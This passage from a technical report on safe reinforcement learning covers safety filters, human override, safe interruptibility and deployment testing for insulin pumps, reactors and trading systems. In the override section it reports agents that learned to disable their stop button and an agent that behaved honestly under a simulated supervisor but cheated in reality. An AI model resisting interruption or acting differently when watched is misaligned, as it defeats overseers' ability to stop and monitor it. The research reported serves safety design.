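*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a safety filter does not have to reduce the final reward. This holds even if the filter slows learning or the policy keeps proposing commands that the filter overrides, two problems researchers have worried about. If the filter intervenes only when it must, the policy can still choose every safe command. The best policy in the filtered environment, run with the same filter, therefore earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

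The proof assumes that every run starts in the largest controlled invariant set, that the process does not change over time and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes a perfect filter, which is a much stronger requirement because it takes the exact boundary of that set to build one. The comparison is with the best policy that never fails, so the theorem doesn't show that risk can be eliminated without reducing reward.

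The experiments used a simulated car in two tasks, with five random starts each. One filter simulated the fallback for up to 100 steps to check that the car could stop. It allowed no violations during training, and the policies earned at least as much reward as CPO and an unconstrained learner. A second filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than CPO or the unconstrained learner.

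These results probably overstate the benefits of filtering, for two reasons. First, the fallback was itself a learned policy that had trained for two million steps in the simulator, and the violation counts cover only the 100,000 to 150,000 training steps after that. Second, a car is safe while stationary, but a hot reactor needs continuous cooling.

### Recovery with a learned model

A filter can also learn its model while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) starts with a simple linear fallback and a small invariant set calculated beforehand. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction, learns how the rest of the system behaves. Before each action, the method predicts one step under the policy and up to N steps under the fallback. The policy may act only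 if the whole range of uncertainty stays in the safe set and ends inside the invariant set.

Each check has its own permitted chance of failure, and these add up. On a simulated hopping robot, allowing a 0.0001 chance of failure at each of 1,000 steps guaranteed only a 90% probability of staying safe for the whole run. The measured results were better than this guarantee. The table shows average reward and, in brackets, the measured probability of staying safe at the end of training.

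| Task | Recovery-based shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Balancing a pole while moving | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Avoiding an obstacle, harder version | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The shield was fully safe in all ten tasks by the end of training. But there were violations early in training, before the model had enough data, when a live system would most need protection. The guarantee also assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve. On the obstacle tasks, Goodall's tests rejected that assumption for every prediction from the 12th step to the 20th.

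The hopping robot's perfect score came from the fallback controller, which kept the robot upright. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never had control. Goodall attributes the constant intervention to the difficulty of finding a good fallback and a large enough invariant set for a complex system. A designer should therefore report a filter's intervention rate alongside its safety record.

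Checking 100 steps ahead took about 6.5 seconds in the pole-balancing task, which is far too slow for a falling pole but would be acceptable for a pump that sets its dose every five minutes. The method's required starting point is the obstacle for the pump, because no linear fallback can bring a patient back into range after an overdose.

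## Human override

People can sometimes rescue a process when every automatic fallback has failed, for example by eating sugar after an insulin overdose. Designers therefore often give someone the power to approve, veto, replace or stop the controller's actions. How much this helps depends on how long the person has to respond and whether they can still recover the process.

### Four forms of override

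The main difference between the forms is what happens when nobody responds.

| Form | If nobody responds | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | the action does not happen | infrequent decisions that can safely wait |
| Veto within a time window | the action goes ahead | actions that can wait a few minutes but not indefinitely |
| Takeover | the controller carries on | a long time to harm and a process that must keep running |
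| Emergency stop | the controller carries on | a process with a safe state that lasts until help arrives |

An operator could approve each of the reactor's half-hourly settings, as long as the tank stays safe on its current settings until the operator decides. At five minutes per decision, this would take four hours a day. Requiring approval for each dose would not suit the pump, because a sleeping patient could not approve doses and would get no insulin.

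With a veto, the pump could alert the patient to an unusually large meal dose and deliver it after five minutes unless the patient cancelled it. This would protect only a patient who is awake to cancel it.

Takeover is the natural choice when stopping is dangerous. If an insulin pump fails, for example, the patient has to inject by hand. The person taking over therefore needs the skill and equipment to run the process manually.

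An emergency stop must bring the process into its safe state, which can take more than switching off the controller. In the reactor, it must shut off the initiator and start full cooling. For the share seller, it must cancel the orders already in the market and prevent new ones.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "in the loop" for a person who approves each decision, "on the loop" for one who monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and "over the loop" for one who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. An engineer who reviews a month of pump records is over the loop, and may improve the controller but cannot stop an overdose as it happens.

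### The argument for relying on a person

The argument that a controller is safe because a person can override it has five premises:

1. The person notices that something is wrong.
2. They notice in time.
3. They judge the situation better than the controller does.
4. They can act on their judgement.
5. The process is still recoverable when they take charge.

The argument requires all five conditions to hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the override would work only 59% of the time.

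### Noticing in time

People who hear too many alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In adult intensive care, devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. More than 80% of alarms need no clinical action.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed two months of patient-monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. About 85% of the 396,011 alarms were technical, signalling problems such as a loose sensor. Staff confirmed the most severe clinical alarms after a median of 11 seconds. For less severe clinical alarms the median was 132 seconds, and a quarter took more than 878 seconds, or nearly 15 minutes. These figures measure when someone confirmed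 the alarm, which may not be when they helped the patient. The researchers also could not tell which alarms were false.

Staff took longer to confirm alarms when there were more of them. In interviews, 20 staff members said it was unclear who was responsible for alarms. One physician said that colleagues may not react because they think an alarm is someone else's problem.

The Joint Commission, a US healthcare accreditor, reported 98 alarm-related injuries, including 80 deaths, for January 2009 to June 2012 (cited in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*). If a designer lowers an alarm threshold to be safe, the extra alarms may slow the response to the ones that matter. It is better to reserve alarms for situations in which a person can do something useful, and to name the person who must respond.

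### Judging better than the controller

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

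Intensive care physicians did much better in a simulation by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Each of 38 physicians chose doses for six simulated patients with sepsis, then saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI system. The researchers asked whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, or 92% including cases where they asked for a senior opinion.

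It probably helped that the unsafe doses in this study were extreme, that the physicians were under no time pressure, and that they had already chosen a dose of their own. Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, also gave an answer before seeing the AI's. Wrong AI feedback lowered their accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points, though by 9.6 points among students. Asking people for their own judgement first may therefore reduce automation bias, but the two studies are too different for this comparison to prove it.

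Some experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies without such evidence tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.

People can also override a controller too often. In Festor and colleagues' study, physicians stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose one recommended dose in 100 is unsafe and physicians stop doses at the same rates in practice. Out of 10,000 doses, they would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones and 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones. About 97% of their interventions would replace a safe dose, so the effect on patients would depend heavily on how good the replacements were.

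### Being able to act

Overriding the system has to be easy. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding must not harm a person's career. For example, an operator whose bonus depends on output has a reason to hesitate before stopping a reactor.

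A person who rarely does a task may also lose the skill to take it over. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

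The study was observational, and the analysis may not have fully corrected for differences between the two groups of patients. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion, as its title indicates. Loss of skill is plausible but not established. Regular practice without the controller, perhaps in a simulator, is a sensible precaution for anyone expected to take over.

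### Taking over while recovery is possible

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if someone can prevent it just before it happens. In Pong, a player can keep the paddle out of a forbidden zone by moving it at the last moment. But a player who is about to lose a point often can't save the point, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. An insulin overdose is more like the lost point, because stopping the pump afterwards is not enough to prevent harm.

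A person also needs an earlier handover than an automatic fallback does, because the process keeps changing while they work out what is wrong. Suppose the cooling in the invented tank from the discussion of safety filters sticks at 5 °C per step. After a handover at 90 °C, the tank reaches 91, 92.5 and then 94.75 °C. Full cooling can prevent an accident only up to 94 °C, so the person has two steps to respond, compared with one if the handover came at 92 °C.

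### A time budget

An override can work only if

detection + diagnosis + action < time to harm.

"Detection" is the time from the wrong action until someone attends to the alarm, and "action" includes the time the remedy takes to work. The table's two attention times, 2 minutes and 11 seconds, are medians from Johansson and colleagues. All the other times are assumptions.

| | Overdose, patient awake | Overdose, patient asleep | Reactor runaway | Oversized share order |
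|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: until the alarm | 30 min | 30 min | 10 min | 0 s |
| Detection: until someone attends | 2 min | 30 min | 1 min | 11 s |
| Diagnosis | 3 min | 5 min | 5 min | 20 s |
| Action | 15 min | 15 min | 5 min | 1 s |
| Total | 50 min | 80 min | 21 min | 32 s |
| Time to harm | 60 min | 60 min | 20 min | 5 s |

The patient who is awake has ten minutes to spare only if they respond to the alarm in a typical time. If they took 15 minutes, as staff in Sweden did for about a quarter of the less severe alarms, the total would be 63 minutes. A designer should therefore allow for slow responses.

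When the patient is awake, the longest delay is waiting for glucose to fall far enough to set off the alarm. If the pump raised the alarm as soon as its estimate of active insulin was too high, the total delay would fall to 20 minutes for a patient who is awake and 50 minutes for one who is asleep. A person with a ketone alarm is a much better safeguard against too little insulin than against too much, because too little takes hours to do harm.

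The reactor's operator would take 21 minutes to complete a shutdown, which is one minute too long to prevent harm. An automatic shutdown would take 15 minutes because it skips the six minutes the operator needs to notice and diagnose the problem. The operator is more useful for handling slow problems, such as gradual fouling of the cooling jacket, and for approving settings before they take effect, when the review doesn't reduce the time available to prevent harm.

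A share order needs an automatic size limit, but a person can still limit losses that build up over many orders. If a faulty program loses £1,000 a minute, stopping it after five minutes keeps the loss to about £5,000.

### How overrides change what a policy learns

If the policy is still learning, overrides affect its training. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. This reduces the average reward for carrying boxes to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, although its designers consider carrying more important.

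A policy can also learn to prevent interruptions. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulated agent that learned to leave the square where it earned reward, disable its stop button and return.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions in training, it ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property, and that a similar algorithm called Sarsa does not. The difference lies in how each values an action:

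- Q-learning uses the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.
- Sarsa uses the reward plus the discounted value of the next action that actually happens.

Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but a person replaces it with one worth 2. Q-learning still uses 10 to update the value of the previous action, so the intervention does not lower that value. Sarsa uses 2 and learns to avoid states in which people intervene. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa's update use an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

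The proof for Q-learning has demanding conditions:

- The process has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- Rewards are bounded, and the size of the learning updates shrinks at a suitable rate.
- Interruptions are not certain to work, although their probability of working approaches 1 over time.

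The last condition keeps interruptions from blocking exploration. In one of the permitted schedules, the stop button works with probability 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. An emergency stop designed to fail some of the time is unacceptable in any plant. A wrecked reactor also violates the condition that the agent can always return. The theorem concerns whether interruptions bias what the agent learns, not whether they prevent accidents.

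Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, the family that includes PPO and CPO, can easily have the same property. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested four algorithms in a small grid world with an off switch. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies, a policy-search method, learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and a version of Sarsa that ignores interventions did not.

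In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour and stopped it from acting in reality if it cheated in the simulation. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality. Q-learning cheated in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. Q-learning's indifference to intervention has a drawback. In a grid world where drinking whisky made later actions erratic, the algorithms that left the off switch alone also failed to avoid the whisky.

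A policy can also come to rely on overrides. If a person always corrects the pump's excessive doses, training never includes the lows that those doses would cause, and the policy may keep choosing such doses after the person has left. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps a self-driving car on the road during training but is absent when the car is in use. A designer can record a cost for each override, but this also gives the policy an incentive to avoid the supervisor. The controller's actions should therefore not be able to affect the override mechanism.

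### Blocking catastrophes by hand

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a person could prevent every catastrophe while an agent learned to play Atari games. For about four and a half hours, the person watched each frame of a slowed-down game and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the supervision.

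The experiments used locally avoidable catastrophes, such as entering a forbidden zone in Pong or shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. Blocked agents caused no catastrophes in these two games and still played well. Agents that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent's neural network gradually forgot how bad they were. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

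The method failed in Road Runner, where the agent was not supposed to die on the first level. Dying at the right moment let it repeat the level and earn more points. An early Blocker worked until the agent had played 16 million frames and found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen, which the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels and retrained the Blocker. The final death rate was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

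The human labour required is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

The method becomes impractical once the controller is reasonably good, because dangerous actions are then too rare to collect quickly. In Pong, collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). If the agent had already learned to attempt a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, it would have taken about 110 days. For a pump that proposes a dangerous dose once in 100,000 decisions, it would take about 114 years of operation.

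Later methods reduced how much people had to watch the system and made more use of their corrections. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several of these methods. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, and the policy learns by imitation. ThriftyDAgger bases interventions on how unfamiliar or risky a state is. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's corrections need not be nearly optimal. HIL-SERL stores the corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary training experience.

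In *UniIntervene++*, a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, with human takeover as a last resort. This reduces the burden on the operator but makes safety depend more on the second agent. Saunders and colleagues had warned that an algorithm that decides when to call a person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

### What the EU AI Act requires

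The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
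- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, and it sets no response time. Its stop provision suits the share-selling system and, with full cooling, the reactor. It suits the insulin pump poorly because a patient without insulin is safe for only a few hours, so the provider would need to combine the stop with an alarm and another supply of insulin.

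The Act's provision on automation bias is also limited. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but awareness alone may do little if overriding the system takes more effort than accepting its output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems, as asymmetric.

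The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would probably include the pump.

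The reactor's position is less clear. The amendment moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime, and under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery regulation. Trading is not among the areas White & Case lists, so the share seller probably falls outside Article 14.

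## Deciding whether a trained controller is safe enough to use

An override limits the damage a bad controller can do, but someone must first decide whether to switch the controller on. If a policy met its cost limit in training, that shows only that it is safe on the process it was trained on.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL in the patient used for training and by 60 in another. A policy that gives two units at 160 mg/dL brings the first patient to 80, which is safe, and the second to 40, which is a severe low. If the state does not include insulin sensitivity, the policy can receive the same state for both patients when it picks the dose.

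### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

Kwon and colleagues measured the effect of such a change on eight constrained training algorithms, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Their simulated patients had type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump or type 2 without one, and were children, adolescents or adults. In each of these nine groups, they trained every algorithm on one patient for five million steps. They then tested the policies on nine other patients for seven simulated days.

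Time in range is the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the risk index rises as glucose gets dangerously low or high. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms achieved more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5. On the unseen patients, all seven missed both targets. CPO's time in range fell from 87.3% to 76.7%, and the other six lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points. The eighth, PCPO, achieved only 37% time in range even on its training patients.

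Training on one patient is a harsh test, since a manufacturer could simulate hundreds, but Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on individual patients are scarce. They judged the policies by clinical measures, not by the cost that the algorithms had constrained, so the results don't directly show how often the policies broke their training limits. Still, the drop is large and appeared in every algorithm that had worked in the first place.

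The researchers then added a predictive shield without retraining the policies. The shield forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead for the doses the policy is most likely to choose, using recent readings to adapt the forecast to the patient. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or gets too close to 180, the shield makes the policy less likely to choose that dose. The table shows how much time in range changed for unseen patients, in percentage points.

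| | Average of eight algorithms | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | +4.5 | +8.1 (PPO-Lagrangian) | −0.2 (CUP) |
| Type 2, pump | +7.8 | +14.2 (PPO-Lagrangian) | +2.0 (PCPO) |
| Type 2, no pump | +4.4 | +11.8 (CRPO) | +0.7 (TRPO-Lagrangian) |

In type 1 diabetes, the shield did not help CUP or PCPO. It works by adjusting the probabilities of the policy's actions, so it can do little for a policy that rarely produces a good one. In type 2 patients without a pump, the shield also made glucose more variable under three algorithms, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to the meals it prescribes when glucose gets low.

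The fixed-rule shield described earlier, which reduced lows but increased highs, raised the average risk index compared with no shield in 23 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. It stopped insulin when glucose was below 100 and falling, forced a meal below 70, and forced a correction dose above 250 if little insulin was active. A correction dose could lower glucose too far, which triggered a meal and then another high. In type 1 diabetes, however, this shield prevented more lows than the predictive shield under every algorithm.

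### The theorem and the shield as built

Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the predictive shield. It assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, then

P(glucose stays at or above 70) ≥ 1 − α.

With ε = 10, the lowest forecast value must be at least 80, so true glucose is at least 70 if the forecast is at most 10 too high.

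The assumption is hard to meet because it has to hold in each state where the shield relies on it. A low error rate averaged over ordinary days is not enough, since the shield approves a dangerous dose exactly when the forecast is too high. The margin of 10 mg/dL is about twice the forecast's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in one set of simulated data. In another test, on unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1, and it exceeded 10 mg/dL in five of the nine groups. For those children, α is probably large, which would make the guarantee weak.

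The working shield also differs from the one in the theorem. It subtracts a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from the scores of risky actions, instead of forbidding them, before the policy converts scores to probabilities. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose a 90% chance and a safe dose 10%. A penalty of 5 multiplies the odds of the dangerous dose by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007, so its chance is still 5.7%. With a penalty of 15, the chance is about three in a million.

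The shield also pauses its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there made it order repeated, unnecessary meals. The simulator still rejects extra insulin below 70, and the shield still discourages larger doses above 70, but the theorem does not cover this range, where a low is closest. The case for this shield therefore rests on the experiments, which all used simulated patients.

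### Judging a policy from old records

Before a hospital tries a new policy on patients, it can estimate the results from records of past treatment. This is off-policy evaluation. The best-known approach, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the weight for one patient as

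w = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the recorded action ÷ clinicians' probability of it).

The estimate is the average, across patients, of each patient's weight times their total reward. With enough data, it is correct on average as long as the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

The method fails when clinicians rarely did what the policy proposes. Suppose we have records of 1,000 patients whose clinicians chose a high dose 5% of the time, and the new policy always chooses one. The table shows how quickly the amount of evidence shrinks as the number of decisions grows.

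| Decisions per patient | Patients who match throughout | Weight of each | Effect of one more death on the estimated death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 2 percentage points |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 400 | 40 percentage points |
| 3 | probably none | 8,000 | 800 percentage points |

A death rate cannot change by 800 points, so the estimate is useless. If clinicians never gave the dose, the records contain no evidence about it. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) calls this gap a positivity violation.

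Long sequences of decisions make even policies close to current practice hard to evaluate from past records. If each of a deterministic pump policy's 288 daily decisions had an independent 99% chance of matching the old controller's, the policy would match only about 6% of whole days (0.99²⁸⁸ ≈ 0.055). In records of intensive care for sepsis, Gottesman and colleagues found that only 25 of 3,855 test patients had nonzero weight in the evaluation of a learned policy. One estimate ranked never treating anyone as the best policy, because the untreated patients had been less ill to begin with.

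Other methods avoid such weights but can fail in different ways. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied anti-clotting treatment for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Importance weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 94 patients, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the total reward under the new policy. With one reward design, the learned policy appeared to beat physicians, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0002).

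The reward was based largely on patients' disability three months later, which reflects the severity of the stroke as well as the quality of treatment. When Rhee subtracted the part of the outcome that patients' initial condition predicted, the gain shrank by three quarters and could easily have been chance (p = 0.29). A small p-value is therefore not enough to show that a controller improves treatment when the outcome also reflects how ill patients were at the start. Even the original gain was only about 6% of the smallest difference that matters to patients.

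Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to check how many patients substantially affect the estimate of a policy's performance, and to evaluate only policies similar to what clinicians already do. Staying close to current practice limits how much a learned policy can improve on it, as in offline learning.

### Replacing a controller only on strong evidence

An estimate can be too high by luck, especially if the designer picked the best-looking of many policies. High-confidence policy improvement guards against this. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, call an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy performing below a chosen baseline is at most δ. Their procedure is as follows:

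1. Set aside four fifths of the recorded runs for a final test.
2. Use the remaining fifth to find one candidate policy.
3. Use the test data to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's average reward, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the baseline. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the old controller stays.

The separate test data matter because every extra test is another chance of a false pass. If a designer independently tested 20 inadequate policies, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%.

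The risk of error also accumulates when a controller is updated repeatedly. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound on the chance of an error over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. With weekly updates and δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 weeks. Keeping the total at 5% over a year would require a δ of about 0.1% each week, and much more data.

The method assumes that the process will stay the same in future use as it was in the records, so it does not protect against distribution shift. It also bounds average reward, so a designer who wants to limit harm needs a similar test with an upper bound on cost. Even that test provides little evidence about a harm too rare to appear in the records.

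A new policy can replace the old controller only where there is enough evidence, rather than being accepted or rejected as a whole. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes a method that copies the old controller's probabilities for any action that appears in the data fewer than a set number of times in a state. For an insulin pump, that would allow changes to ordinary breakfast doses but not to doses during a rare illness. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), Sawarni, Jin and colleagues let a policy defer to a safe default where several near-optimal policies disagree. Their theory covers single decisions, so it would not account for insulin still active from an earlier dose.

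### How much testing a rare harm requires

The rule of three gives the amount of trouble-free operation needed to show that a harm is rare. If each decision has probability p of causing the harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ 3 / p.

Seeing no harm in that many decisions rules out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence.

The tolerable rate in the earlier pump example was one severe low per ten patient-years, or 9.5 in ten million decisions. Showing that the true rate is lower takes about 3.15 million decisions without a severe low, which is 30 patient-years. A trial of 1,000 patients could collect that in 11 days, but the calculation depends on several assumptions:

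- Every decision carries the same risk, independently of the others, which is not true of severe lows. If one patient in 20 is at high risk, a trial of 30 patients has a 21% chance of including none of them.
- The trial conditions match ordinary use. Eleven days in June would not cover winter illness or a worn-out sensor.
- The trial detects every severe low.
- Nobody changes the controller. Retraining it produces a new policy, and the count has to start again.

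The test is also hard to pass. A controller with half the tolerable rate would average 1.5 severe lows in 30 patient-years and would have only a 22% chance of having none. If one occurs, the trial must run for about 47 patient-years in total to support the same conclusion. Designers should therefore plan for a longer trial and decide in advance how many events they will accept.

Showing that the reactor has no more than one runaway in 50,000 start-ups would take about 150,000 start-ups without one, or 3,000 years at 50 a year. (The figure of 184,000 given for robust shields is higher because it comes from a two-sided confidence interval.) A simulator could run that many, but the result would only be as good as its model of a runaway. Evidence about such a rare failure has to come mainly from the physics, the automatic shutdown and measurements of more frequent warning signs.

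### DEPLOY-RL: deploy, reject or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal test for trained controllers in continuous industrial processes. The operator first writes a "deployment contract", which states the range of conditions the controller must handle, the highest acceptable failure probability, the tolerated chance of a wrong approval and the fallback controller. In the experiments, a trained controller counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios.

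The method first runs the policy in simulation under sensor noise, delays and other stresses. Each run gets a score based on constraint violations, the worst results and recovery time, and a score below 0.8 counts as a failure. The method then uses a statistical model to choose further tests near the boundary between success and failure, favouring conditions that are likely under the contract. Finally, a neural network estimates the policy's risk, p̂, from the results.

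To correct for underestimates, the method compares the network's estimates with the measured safety of 500 other policies and derives a margin q. The decision is then:

- deploy if p̂ + q is at most 5%
- reject if p̂ is above 5%
- abstain otherwise, and use the fallback controller.

The method guarantees that the probability of a policy being both approved and unsafe is at most 10%. The share of approved policies that are unsafe can be higher. If the method assessed 100 policies and approved 20, ten of which were unsafe, it would be within the 10% limit even though half the approved policies were unsafe.

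The experiments used a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the policies DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. DEPLOY-RL gave a definite answer for 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. When it could not abstain, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 16.4%, which suggests that abstaining accounted for much of the benefit.

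The guarantee also assumes that the policy under test comes from the same source as the 500 policies used for calibration. Jang and colleagues note that selecting policies can break this assumption, and a company would normally submit the policy from its best training run. Changed operating conditions matter even more. When they differed from the contract by 30%, unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%, or to 9.2% if the team kept recalibrating.

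These error rates could be acceptable in a paper mill, which can recycle paper with the wrong moisture content. They are far too high for a reactor that is allowed at most one runaway in 50,000 start-ups. Jang and colleagues say their method should not replace existing certification for aircraft or medical devices and does not remove the gap between simulation and reality. They recommend combining it with checks on the simulator, regular recalibration and shadow running.

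### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the new controller receives live measurements and records what it would do, while the existing controller stays in charge. This can expose faulty sensor connections, slow calculations and states unlike those in training, without putting anyone at risk. Experts can also review the cases where the two controllers' decisions differ most.

Shadow running cannot show the results of the new controller's actions. If the new controller would have given two more units of insulin, the next glucose reading does not reflect them, and its next decision starts from a state that the old controller produced. A month of shadow running without a severe low therefore cannot be counted towards the new controller's safety record under the rule of three. For the share seller, shadow running cannot show how the market would have reacted to the new controller's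 orders.

A staged release gradually gives the controller real authority. For the pump, it could begin with ten closely monitored patients and expand only if the results met criteria set in advance. The table compares a pump that causes severe lows at the tolerable rate with one that causes them at ten times that rate.

| Stage | Patient-years | Severe lows expected at the tolerable rate | At ten times that rate |
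|---|---|---|---|
| 10 patients for 30 days | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 100 patients for 90 days | 25 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 patients for a year | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

The small stage limits the harm but provides little evidence about severe lows. Even the pump that is ten times too dangerous has a 44% chance of causing none among the ten patients. The decision to expand should therefore depend on more frequent signs of trouble, such as minutes below 70 mg/dL and how often the shield intervenes. The 100-patient stage would almost certainly reveal the dangerous pump, but about 25 severe lows would occur if nobody stopped the stage early, so a rule for stopping is as important as a rule for expanding.

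A plant with one reactor can't start with a small group, but it can limit the controller to small changes around the settings its operators already use, then widen the range. The share seller can start with small orders. These early stages don't test the most dangerous conditions, because small orders barely move the price and a reactor near its usual settings is far from a runaway. Each increase in the controller's authority therefore needs its own test, with a way to restore the previous limits if the controller fails.

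## Medical control: insulin and intensive care

An insulin pump has to keep dosing while its user is asleep. In an intensive care unit, doctors and nurses will keep treating the patient even if the software makes no recommendation. Partly for that reason, designers let insulin controllers act alone within tight limits, while learned systems for intensive care mostly give advice.

### Why low glucose comes first

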